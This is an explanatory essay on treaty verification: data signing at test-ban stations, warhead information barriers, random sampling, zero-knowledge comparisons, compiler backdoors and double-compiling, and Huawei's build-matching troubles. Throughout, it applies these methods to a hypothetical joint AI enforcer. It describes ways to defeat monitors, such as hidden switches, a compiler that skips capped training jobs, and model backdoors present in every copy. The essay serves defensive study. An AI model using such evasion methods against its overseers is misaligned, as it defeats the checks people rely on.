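The stations of the nuclear test ban treaty's International Monitoring System monitor the ground and oceans for explosions and sample the air for radioactive material. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how these stations sign their data. A security token at the station generates a signing key and a matching public key. The public key goes through a secure portal to a certificate authority, which issues signed statements of which public key belongs to which station. The station signs its data frame by frame. The International Data Centre in Vienna and member states' own data centres check the signatures. If a signature fails, the Vienna centre does not use that data to detect events. Stations must also check the signature on every remote command.

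The signing key is at the station, on the host's soil, and anyone who checks the data needs only the public key. Member states nominate the people who do much of the work of managing the keys. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a course held in April 2026, taught them to generate keys, request certificates and install the certificates. An operator loyal to the host might try to register a key made elsewhere and use it to sign false data.

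Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe a defence against this at an unnamed organisation whose work closely resembles the test-ban network's. Observers at the station watch the device generate its keys, then sign the public key and send it to a central office. Several operators there must each approve the request before the certificate authority issues a certificate. The designers also considered splitting the authority's signing key among several holders, but they found no practical way to do so with the American signature standard, which many members wanted. Those members preferred it because its keys could only sign, and they did not want to help spread a technology, such as RSA, whose keys could also encrypt.

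That preference did not rule out hidden messages. The American standard and the version of it that the monitoring stations now use both require a fresh random number for each signature, as ElGamal's scheme does, so a dishonest token could hide bits in that number. The risk is easier to accept at a seismic station, which probably holds fewer secrets than a missile silo or an AI company's data centre.

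The arrangements were also a burden. At least six contractors around the world helped to specify them, and when Crawford and Chadwick wrote, only between a quarter and a third of the sites were sending signed data. Staff who understood the system believed it worked but disliked the extra procedures, while those who did not understand it tended to think the effort outweighed the benefit. Crawford and Chadwick concluded that trust depended on the number of countries, people and sensors involved, which the organisation had before it signed any data. A and B have only two governments between them, so they would have to invite outsiders to get anything similar.

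The organisation supplied signed data, but each government insisted on judging for itself whether the data was true and what it proved. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), Draelos recommended that stations sign their data and keep recent copies, and named the Vienna data centre as a potential single point of failure. If the centre altered a record, a national data centre with the station's certificate would see that the signature no longer matched. If it withheld a record, the station's own copy could expose the gap.

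### Valid signatures on false readings

A signature shows which key signed the data and that nobody has changed the data since, but not whether the sensor measured the ground correctly. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons assumed that the parties could cheat only by manipulating the data, although Sandia's abstract of the paper described "a complete technical solution". If B digs out the seismometer and mounts it on soft padding, the module will still put a valid signature on every muffled reading.

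B might also open the module, extract the signing key, and then sign anything it liked. *Authentication Without Secrets* (Pierson and Robertson, 2015) calls systems that rely on a secret key brittle, because a single leaked secret defeats them completely. It adds that a skilled adversary with physical access has a good chance of extracting the secret. A host has physical access for years. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a sensor whose enclosure destroys the key when it detects tampering. The sensor also numbers its messages, so B cannot pass off an old recording as a new one.

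The test-ban stations keep their equipment in locked vaults or cabinets with switches that report an intrusion. Because a switch cannot detect what B does to the ground outside, analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background readings and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. A large earthquake sends waves past stations in many countries, and B cannot control when it happens or what the other stations record. If B's station barely registers the earthquake, the analysts have reason to send someone to inspect it.

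A joint enforcer would need independent evidence of the same kind. A power meter in B's data centre could sign every reading while B fed extra chips through a second cable that bypassed it. A could order an unannounced test job and check that the meter showed the expected rise, but this would not reveal the chips on the second cable. To find those, A would need another source, such as the electricity supplier's records or satellite measurements of the building's heat.

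All these designs also assume that B will let A see the readings. Seismic data is harmless enough to share, but the measurements that would identify a nuclear warhead could also reveal its design.

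## Warhead inspection devices that both sides must trust

Suppose A agrees to dismantle a hundred nuclear warheads and presents a hundred sealed containers. B wants to know that each container holds a warhead and not scrap metal with a radioactive source inside. Radiation detectors could help B tell the difference, but B could also learn from the readings how A designs its weapons. Past treaties avoided this problem. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues point out in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* that inspectors under START and New START used radiation detectors to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, and never to measure a warhead.

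A is the host here and B is the monitor, and any device that measures the containers has to satisfy both. Certification is the host's check that the device is safe to use near nuclear weapons and leaks no secrets. Authentication is the monitor's check that the device is genuine and its results are true. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes each check as fairly straightforward on its own. Doing both is difficult because each party wants to be the last to inspect the device in private.

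If B authenticates the device first, A then takes it away to certify it and may take it apart with no inspector in the room. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes this as a prime opportunity for tampering. If A certifies the device first, B could add a hidden transmitter while authenticating it. The dispute is over "Who gets it last?", in the words of a slide from MacArthur's *Warhead Confirmation* (2014). B has to check the device before it measures a warhead, because afterward A will probably not hand it over. Its parts may still hold secret readings.

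The host usually gets the last chance to inspect the device before it is used. The device has to work inside A's buildings, where A's safety and security rules apply, so A normally supplies the equipment even if both sides designed it. But B can refuse any design it cannot authenticate. Most treaties are also reciprocal, so a host that abuses its position has to expect the same treatment when it is the monitor. MacArthur and colleagues found that both parties want much the same design, one that is simple, modular, fully documented, and free of parts that only one side understands. Only two items on their list of design principles mattered to the host alone. A and B would therefore argue more about who may open the device, and when, than about how to build it.

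Designers were slow to give the monitor's needs equal weight. Karpius and Williams (1999) complained in *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware* that authentication had been an afterthought in most earlier systems, which had caused serious practical problems.

### From detector to indicator light

An information barrier is a combination of equipment and procedures that lets a device measure something secret but show only an agreed answer. In a typical design for plutonium, the host puts the sealed container into a shielded chamber. Each isotope of plutonium gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies. A germanium detector measures these energies, and a computer uses the pattern to calculate the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapons material. Other detectors count neutrons. A plutonium nucleus that splits releases several neutrons at once, so the rate at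 which neutrons arrive in groups helps the computer estimate the plutonium's mass.

Up to this point every number is secret. The computer then compares each result with a threshold that A and B have negotiated, such as a ratio below 0.1 or a mass above 2 kilograms. Only the yes-or-no answers, which specialists call attributes, pass through a data barrier to a panel outside, where each turns a light green or red. Shielding blocks stray signals in both directions, a security watchdog shuts the system down if anyone opens it, and no secrets should remain in memory once the power is off.

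Even a barrier that shows only "valid" or "invalid" can leak secrets. Tolk (2007) warned in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that a short counting time would indicate a stronger source. Reinhardt and colleagues showed with a simulated example that the answer itself can reveal a secret. In their example, a genuine item contains caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to hide which. The barrier counts gamma rays in one band of energies to decide which answer to show. Suppose the monitor already has reason to think that the container holds either a genuine item with yttrium or a fake with too much cobalt. If the barrier shows "valid", the monitor can infer that the second ingredient is yttrium. At one setting, a monitor with the most useful prior knowledge could learn nearly 0.8 of the possible 1 bit of information about that ingredient.

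With a perfect barrier, seeing the answer Y on the panel does not change the monitor's probabilities for the secret X, so p(X | Y) = p(X). This can hold only if the secret and the answer are unrelated, but the properties that identify a warhead are also part of its design. A joint enforcer's verdicts could leak secrets in the same way. If A knows that B has started one of two training runs, and only one of them would exceed the cap, A can infer from a finding of "no breach" which run it is.

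B, by contrast, complains that it sees too little. The barrier hides the object, the measuring equipment and the data, so MacArthur asks why the monitors should believe the lights.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working out how the agency could inspect plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. This Trilateral Initiative took six years and nearly 200 meetings, according to Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo's *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. Each state would decide what material to submit but could not withdraw it afterwards.

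The parties first had to decide how much to verify. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* lists the options. The agency could accept only material that no longer held any secrets, or it could accept material in secret forms without asking whether it came from warheads. More ambitiously, it could confirm that the items were warheads or parts of warheads, or follow warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The parties chose the second option because going further would have raised much greater security concerns. A row of green lights would therefore have confirmed that a container held weapons-grade plutonium but not that A had given up a warhead.

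The working group reviewed every measuring method it could find and concluded that each would reveal secrets to an inspector who saw the raw data. It chose to use an information barrier, which hides the raw data, and to check three attributes: the item contains plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is no more than 0.1, and the mass exceeds a minimum agreed for each facility.

Giving the IAEA reason to believe the result was harder. Shea, who headed the agency's office for the project, explained in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that each country would have to manufacture and certify the instruments used on its own soil. The agency's normal ways of authenticating equipment would not work under these limits, and he called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task". The group considered letting the IAEA build the system and the states review it, but a review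 might have taken 18 months. It preferred to have the states build several copies. The agency would then take one away to examine and put the rest under seal.

The three parties ended the project in 2002. They concluded in their final report that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. But Cliff and colleagues list equipment authentication among the questions the Initiative left unanswered, along with what should happen if a container failed the test and what status the remaining containers would then have. The report's optimism is therefore easier to accept about the measurements than about whether the parties could trust them. Parties building a joint enforcer would also have to settle what happens after a failed test, because that is when the enforcer has to start judging and acting.

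The project ended mainly for political reasons. The United States wanted to submit whole pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. A separate plutonium disposal agreement, signed in 2000, drew attention away from the project. Russia's representative at the agency could not get Moscow's permission to negotiate a final agreement. New governments in both countries then decided to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea later put it.

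While the Initiative was running, American experts showed a Russian delegation an information barrier that measured a secret plutonium item from the US weapons programme. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the visitors chose one of the samples for a second measurement, saw the security watchdog shut the system down, and then examined the equipment up close. In 2014, MacArthur still called it the only measurement of its kind.

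### The Russian-built AVNG

VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, used American funding to build AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma rays), a working system based on the Trilateral design. Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, note that it relied more on software than American systems did and that its barrier was essentially a shielded room instead of a set of metal boxes.

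VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG system over three days in June 2009. Russian operators ran it in a secure area each morning, while the American observers sat in a conference room with a telephone and watched a video of the work that afternoon. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes how the Americans checked that the video was not an old recording. They telephoned requests such as "smile and wave at the camera" and looked for the response in the video. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, which had to appear in that day's video.

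The AVNG had an open mode, which displayed the full readings on a screen, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. The operators tested it on plutonium of known mass and composition. A 3.5-kilogram source with an isotope ratio of 0.07 turned all three lights green. A 1-kilogram source with the same ratio failed the 2-kilogram mass threshold, and a 1-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.25 failed on both mass and composition. The operators also tested a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights were correct every time. VNIIEF also had a 2-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.10, exactly at both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues do not list it among the measurements, so the demonstration is weaker evidence about borderline cases.

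On the third day, the operators filled in a groove that marked one container as unclassified, removed the screen and measured the plutonium again in secure mode. They also opened doors, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the system shut itself down as designed.

None of this rules out what Tolk calls a hidden switch, a feature that makes a device work correctly during testing and give false results in use. Performance tests cannot find such a switch, because it is off while they run. The AVNG's designers tried to block any signal that could trigger one. One computer did the measuring, while a separate control computer received the signals that showed whether the item was secret. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains that data could pass only from the measuring computer to the control computer, so the measuring computer received no information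 about whether the item was secret and performed the same operations either way.

This is a good defence if the machine in Sarov matched its drawings. But the observers had to judge that from a video, and they would still have had to rule out a switch in the control computer, which did have information about the mode. The plutonium samples also came from Russia, although American experts had analysed measurements of them and the operators checked the seals on camera. Thron and colleagues claim only that many layers of evidence increased the observers' confidence, and they doubt that authentication can ever make a monitor certain.

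Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concluded that adversaries can design a measuring system together, but that it takes a great deal of work. The experts had a narrow problem with three agreed attributes, and in the early years they met twice a year and spoke every month. The project still took so long that many of the people working on it changed. MacArthur and colleagues judged that the project had explored some of the issues of joint development but was not a true example of it. By the time the AVNG worked, the Trilateral Initiative had been over for seven years, and no treaty called for such a machine.

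### The British and Norwegian barrier

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier in 2007. It was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had worked together on verifying the dismantling of warheads. Each country built a prototype from the joint design, with a germanium detector, a battery-powered box of commercial electronics, and a green or red light. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) explains that the host could swap any module at the inspectors' request and let them examine the removed one. Even after a measurement, the inspectors could in principle examine every module except the data processor.

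The two countries tested the prototypes in June 2009, in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. Norway played Torland, a fictional nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and Britain played the inspectors from Luvania, another fictional country. Radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for the bomb's fissile core. Both prototypes worked, but Torland supplied all the equipment inside its secure area, and the exercise did not include authenticating it.

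The team later adapted the barrier to plutonium. It tested the new version in 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland, improved the analysis, and tested the barrier again in 2014 on standard samples. It also wrote the software twice, once in the high-level language Ada and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions the chip carries out. Both versions do the same calculation, and the team wanted to know which would be easier to authenticate.

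An exercise in Britain in 2010, with the roles reversed, showed that a sound device would not be enough. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the host would not discuss how it had built its containers and gave the inspectors no plans of the building. The Norwegian inspectors therefore could not judge whether the host might fool the detector and failed to develop a suitable plan for using it. The paper also warns that inspectors who get on well with their hosts may mistake that trust for confidence in the process, a danger that also applies to any equipment that reassures people without giving them evidence.

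In 2015 the two governments still called their barrier a research tool. It could confirm the presence of weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but they had not yet worked out how to interpret its results when only the host country knew what was in the container.

The lack of a treaty held back all three projects, and experts disagree about what to do in the meantime. Luke thinks that research on advanced information barriers is wasted unless it serves a particular agreement, because designers need to know which secrets to protect and how they might leak. Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia, argues that the tools must be ready before negotiations start, because there will be little time for research after that. The AVNG's history supports both views, since its designers made progress by fixing three attributes in advance but still took too long. A and B could start early on the parts of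 an enforcer that any agreement would need, such as meters and secure enclosures, and leave the thresholds to the negotiators.

### Splitting the work between rivals

MacArthur and colleagues proposed a procedure that gives each side most of what it wants. A and B design the device together and, as far as possible, build and test it together. A then certifies several copies. B picks one at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and pull apart, and the two sides lock up the remaining copies under joint seals. They test the chosen device together in A's building and then use it. A has the last private look at every copy, but it doesn't yet know which one will be used and which B will dismantle.

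The joint test is difficult because the device has to recognise kilograms of plutonium, and B can hardly bring its own. Both sides could agree on reference samples, but B would find it difficult to put one into the machine without A knowing which one it was. An electronic pulse generator could imitate the signals from the detectors, but it would not test the detectors themselves. Tolk also suggests buying components anonymously where possible, so that an adversary cannot tamper with parts meant for a particular customer.

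Another approach divides the device. In a design from Sandia, the "red side" handles secret measurements and the "black side" receives only the harmless result. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) has the host supply the red side's hardware and the monitor supply its firmware, the program built into it. Each party also has its own black side, so neither depends on the other's display. The monitor's program can send data only through the host's circuits, and those circuits do the calculation that the monitor wrote. Each side would still have to examine the other's contribution, because the host might build a chip that recognises the monitor's program and changes the answer, and the monitor might write a program that signals a secret by delaying the result slightly.

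Examining a chip thoroughly may be impossible. In a paper in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the physicist Sébastien Philippe and colleagues discuss hardware Trojans, malicious changes to a circuit that add functions, remove them or make it less reliable. A manufacturer can alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors without changing the chip's visible layers, and inspectors had no reliable way to detect this at the time. A Trojan might also activate only at a certain temperature or once the chip has aged, conditions that B might never reproduce in its laboratory.

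For this reason, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) uses an analogue circuit as the barrier instead of digital chips. The circuit measures selected parts of a pattern of neutron flight times and compares one item with another. It reliably rejected a hoax made of depleted uranium when the reference item was highly enriched uranium. Its drawback is that somebody has to change components by hand to make it measure anything else. No analogue circuit could do everything an AI enforcer must do, but A and B could use circuits like this for simple parts of the system, such as a meter or the switch that cuts the power.

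### Choosing units at random

Random selection works because A cannot tell which units B will inspect. Suppose A supplies 20 units, and B randomly picks 10 to dismantle and one of the rest to use. If A has rigged a single unit, B has a 50 per cent chance of dismantling it and only a 5 per cent chance of using it. Otherwise the rigged unit stays in storage and does not help A.

A succeeds if the unit in use is rigged and the ten dismantlings reveal no fault. A could improve its odds by rigging more units, but only if B's inspections are weak.

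| Units rigged, out of 20 | A succeeds if each dismantling of a rigged unit always finds the fault | A succeeds if each one finds it 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 20 | 0% | 60% |

If B always recognises a rigged unit, rigging more than one only makes A more likely to be caught. But suppose A builds a subtle fault into all 20 units, and each dismantling has only a 5 per cent chance of finding it. The unit in use is then certain to be rigged, and the chance that all ten dismantlings miss the fault is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. Rigging every unit gives A better odds than rigging one unless each dismantling has at least a 26 per cent chance of finding the fault.

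The 60 per cent figure also assumes that the inspections are independent. If all ten rely on a microscope that cannot show the fault, they are no better than one. Sampling therefore catches A tampering with a few units, but it is much weaker against a subtle flaw in the shared design, including one that a compromised design tool put into every copy. Better inspection would help more than a larger sample. If B had an even chance of finding the fault in each unit, all ten inspections would miss it only about one time in a thousand.

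MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* against treating the method as a panacea. B learns about the unit in use by examining a different one, so the two must stay identical after B chooses them. B therefore has to guard the first in A's building and the second on its way home. The paper recommends building the system from small modules, which are cheaper to copy and easier to carry away, although very small ones are harder to keep track of. B also has to choose before the measurement, since A will not release a unit that has measured a warhead.

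A and B could sample the servers, meters and chips for a joint enforcer in this way. Sampling copies of the model would not help, because any backdoor would be in every copy, as in the last row of the table.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

An information barrier collects secret data and is designed to contain it. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a check that never collects the data. It is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for proving that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

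Philippe, working with all three of them, explains the idea with marbles. A has two cups and wants to prove to B that they hold the same number of marbles, somewhere between 1 and 100, without revealing the number. If each cup holds 30, A prepares two buckets with 70 marbles each. B chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in both. Each total would be 100 whatever number the cups held, so B learns only that the cups match. If the cups hold different numbers, A can prepare a bucket to bring each cup to 100, but half the time B will empty the cups into the opposite buckets, and the counts will not both be 100. After five rounds, B has about a 97 per cent chance of having caught a cheat.

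For warheads, A presents a reference warhead and the item B wants to check. A neutron beam shines through each one onto an array of gel-filled detectors, where neutrons leave visible bubbles. Beforehand, A secretly loads each set of detectors with a bubble pattern that is the negative of the expected image. If a genuine warhead would produce about 400 bubbles at one spot, A preloads about 600, so the total comes to about 1,000 there and everywhere else. B chooses which set of detectors goes with which item. A uniform image means the items match.

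Random variation could reveal the secret, because a count that averages 400 fluctuates less than one that averages 900. A therefore draws each preload from a Poisson distribution, which the neutron counts also follow. The sum of two Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the total varies by about 32 around 1,000, regardless of how much of it came from the warhead.

This changes the argument about who gets the device last. If A carries out the measurement honestly and correctly, the detectors hold nothing secret afterwards, so B can examine them, which it cannot do with an ordinary information barrier. But if A mixes up the detectors, or if the item differs from the reference, the image may show part of a secret design. This gives A a strong reason not to cheat, but it also means that A could reveal secrets by mistake.

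Marleau objects that A has to prepare the detectors out of B's sight and carry out the measurement itself. B's random choice partly addresses this, because a preload that A has doctored to hide a difference works only with the item it was made for. His own system, CONFIDANTE, doesn't use preloading. R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) describes it as a single detector inside a rotating cylinder with a pattern of openings. The pattern on one half is the inverse of the pattern on the other. Two objects stand on opposite sides of the cylinder, and if they are identical, the peaks in radiation from one exactly fill the dips from the other. The detector then shows a constant rate, and B can watch the data live or run the measurement itself.

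In a test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, CONFIDANTE matched two identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide and told two different objects apart. Like the Princeton method, it could reveal the outlines of poorly aligned objects. Marleau addresses this by reducing the data to a single number, from which nobody could reconstruct the design.

Both methods show only that two objects match, so two identical fakes would pass every test. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that any comparison with a template is only as good as the template. A and B therefore still need some other way to agree on one authentic "golden" warhead. B might pick one without warning from a missile on duty, which would probably be real because A would weaken its own defences by arming its missiles with dummies. B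 would then have to keep that warhead in view, or under seals it trusted, until the test.

The approved copy of a joint enforcer raises the same problem, since matching hashes cannot show that the original was sound.

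## Checking the tools that built the machine

Suppose A and B write the enforcer's software together and read every line before approving it. They read source code, which programmers can follow, but the machine runs an executable, a long string of numbers that a program called a compiler produces from the source. Nobody can read a large executable with any confidence, so A and B have to trust the compiler to translate faithfully. But the compiler is an executable too, and an earlier compiler produced it.

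### A flaw that leaves no trace in the source

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a compiler can exploit the trust placed in it. The paper began as a lecture in October 1983, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). Thompson builds the attack in three stages.

The first stage is a program that prints its own source code. Such a program can also carry any amount of other text.

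In the second stage, a compiler contains information that is no longer in its source. Programmers in the language C write \n for a new line, and Thompson considers adding \v for the vertical tab, character number 11. The existing compiler rejects \v, so the programmer first has to write the number 11 in the new source. Once that version is running, the programmer can replace the number in the source with \v. The compiler's executable supplies the 11 and passes it on to every later version.

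The third stage uses the same trick for sabotage. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a compiler. He could then compile this version once, install it, and restore the clean source. Anyone who recompiled that source with the installed compiler would get a compiler with both alterations.

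The same attack would work on the enforcer. A corrupted compiler could detect the lines that compare a training run with the cap and make them skip any job with a certain label. A and B would find nothing wrong in the source code of either the enforcer or the compiler.

Thompson concluded that people can trust only code they wrote entirely themselves, which rules out almost all the software a government uses. He added that he could have attacked other programs that process code, or even the microcode inside a processor. The lower the level of the attack, he wrote, the harder it is to detect.

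### Compiling twice

For the next 25 years, many specialists thought nobody could detect a successful attack of this kind. Wheeler (2009) developed a test for it in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, building on an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. The test needs the suspect compiler, the source code it was supposedly compiled from, and a second compiler from somewhere else.

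| Step | Compiler that runs | What it compiles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | The suspect | The suspect's source | Should equal the suspect, but a corrupted compiler can pass too |
| First compilation | The second compiler | The suspect's source | A first-stage compiler, which will differ from the suspect |
| Second compilation | The first-stage compiler | The suspect's source | A second-stage compiler, which must equal the suspect bit for bit |

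The first-stage compiler differs from the suspect because two compilers rarely translate a program into the same numbers. But if both translations are faithful, the two executables do the same job. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different executables, but both will print 4. A compiler's output is another executable, so the suspect and the first-stage compiler should produce identical files when they compile the same source.

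If the suspect contains Thompson's alterations, the files will differ. The second compiler adds nothing when it translates the clean source, so the first-stage compiler has no alterations to pass on. The second-stage compiler is therefore also clean and does not match the suspect.

The table covers a compiler that its supplier built with itself. If the supplier built it with an older version, the first compilation must use the older version's source and the second must use the suspect compiler's source.

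A match proves that the suspect executable matches its source, with nothing hidden in it. A and B still have to read the source, because it could itself contain harmful code. The result applies only to the file they tested, so they need to record its hash to recognise it later. The proof assumes that the second compiler interprets the language as the suspect's source requires, that this source describes a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and that nothing in the second compiler or the computers involved would corrupt the result in the same way as the suspect. The last assumption usually rests on evidence about where the tools came from, so Wheeler compares passing the test more to a legal proof than to a mathematical one.

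The second compiler can be slow, and it only has to compile one program. It can even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this result. This makes the test well suited to rivals. A can run it with a compiler that its own engineers wrote, and B can do the same with another. Their first-stage compilers will differ, but both second-stage compilers should match the suspect. Each state can therefore check the same file using a compiler it trusts, without showing that compiler to the other or trusting the other's.

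To defeat the test, a saboteur would have to plant the same flaw in every compiler that A or B might use, before they used it. A compiler that A wrote in secret would be very hard to tamper with. Wheeler argues that this gives the defender the advantage, which in computer security usually belongs to the attacker, who needs to find only one weak point.

He tried the method on a small Lisp compiler that another researcher had deliberately corrupted. The corrupted compiler handled a program for calculating factorials correctly, but when given a login program, it substituted a false version. Double-compiling produced a file that matched the uncorrupted version of the compiler and differed from the corrupted one. A list of the differences showed the planted code.

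Wheeler's main test was on GCC, a large and widely used C compiler, with Intel's compiler as the second one. He chose an old version of GCC because Intel's compiler gave error messages on several newer ones. GCC wrote the name of its working folder into the executable, so he had to use the same folder name throughout. The files still differed. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process copied a small library from one stage to the next without recompiling it, contrary to its documentation. Once he corrected this, the files matched. The mismatch had not come from tampering, but A and B could not have known that until they found the cause.

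### Building the same program in two places

After A and B have checked the compiler by double-compiling, they have to use it to build the enforcer's software. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets the same executable, bit for bit. If the build is reproducible, A and B can each build the software at home and compare hashes. Programmers have to keep anything that varies between builds, such as the time of day, file locations and the contents of unused memory, from affecting the executable.

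Reproducible builds protect against a saboteur who swaps the executable after one state has built it, or who has broken into only one of the two build systems, but not against Thompson's attack. If both states use the same corrupted compiler, they will get the same corrupted program, and the hashes will match. A and B therefore need to test the compiler first.

They could also avoid relying on any large compiler at the start. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Courtès and Nieuwenhuizen, 2023) describes how the GNU Guix project builds a collection of software from a 357-byte program. The program turns pairs of typed digits into bytes, and a patient person can check it by hand. It builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on to a simple C compiler and eventually a modern GCC. A and B would have to read the source of every step, but they would not need a second full compiler.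 The small program would still have to run on a chip and, usually, an operating system that somebody else had made.

Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* proposes checking each stage of treaty equipment's development against the last stage that both sides have accepted. The two sides start from agreed requirements and work through the source code and circuit diagrams to the finished device, confirming at each stage that the result has every agreed function and no others.

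Some of these comparisons are exact, such as checking whether two hashes match. Others are functional: someone has to judge whether two different things do the same job. Functional comparisons are likely to leave some doubt, and for many stages the tools do not yet exist. Wheeler's test and reproducible builds replace one functional comparison, between compiled software and its source, with an exact one. The comparison between the source and the requirements is still functional.

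A trained model is harder to check in this way, because its weights come from a training run, not a compiler. A and B could treat training as a build, repeat it with the same data, code and random numbers, and compare the weights. But chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits gets 100 if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. When thousands of chips share the work, the order can change from one run to the next, so the builders would have to fix it in advance. A full repeat would also take about as much computing as the original run. A match would prove that the declared data and code had produced the weights, but it would not show what the model had learned from the data.

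### Huawei's source code in Banbury

Britain spent about a decade trying to match source code to the software of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker it did not fully trust. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed British security clearance. They inspected the source code of equipment used in British networks, and from 2014 an oversight board led by the head of Britain's cyber security agency supervised their work.

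The inspection was useful only if the source code in Banbury had produced the software in the networks. The centre first tried to confirm this in 2011, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). It could not, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide all the code and the environments for building it.

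The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* records that the complete code arrived in 2017, three months early. Huawei then examined four products from different parts of its range and found that none had repeatable builds. After much work, Huawei and the centre managed to build one of the four repeatedly from source. The board told the government that it could give "only limited assurance" about the risks.

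In March 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that no British operator could use the one repeatable version, because it depended on other software versions their networks did not have. The centre had not finished checking the other three products. It had found build machines full of files from earlier builds, and compilers that could give different results from the same source. Some components had the same version number but different contents. One version of a mobile base station's software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions.

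The board concluded that nobody could be confident that the software in British networks had been built from exactly the source code that was inspected. The cyber security agency blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

Nobody found sabotage, but mismatches in Huawei's build process had so many innocent causes that a deliberate one would have been hard to notice, and a dishonest supplier could have used the disorder as an excuse. A mismatch is a useful warning only if mismatches are rare. A and B would therefore do better to require repeatable builds before anyone writes the enforcer's software than to reconstruct the build process afterwards.

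By the 2020 report, the centre had matched source and software for eight product builds. But each match took a special project, because Huawei's ordinary process did not produce matching builds. The four British operators were also using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) repeated the figure of eight and noted Huawei's commitment to provide matching builds for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020.

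A match is also weak evidence of quality. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in fixed-line equipment, and Huawei's repair introduced another major problem. The government has since closed the oversight board and replaced it with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements", as TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports.

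After the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, the company began replacing the American components in its equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected the centre to need to analyse much more hardware to be equally confident in the new products. When the United States tightened the restrictions in 2020, Britain's cyber security agency advised operators to stop buying some of Huawei's products, partly because it doubted that it could still provide enough assurance about them.

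### From software to chips

A maliciously altered chip could defeat all these software checks by changing one result whenever a certain pattern of data arrives. Wheeler thinks his method could in principle be extended to hardware, but the method requires a way to check whether two things are equal. This takes a moment for two files, but comparing a chip with its design requires microscopes and details that manufacturers often keep secret.

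Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested such a comparison in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One team made small changes to the layouts of four chips, with features from 90 to 28 nanometres. The other team photographed the manufactured chips with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the layouts. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among some 1.5 million circuit cells, or roughly one in 3,000.

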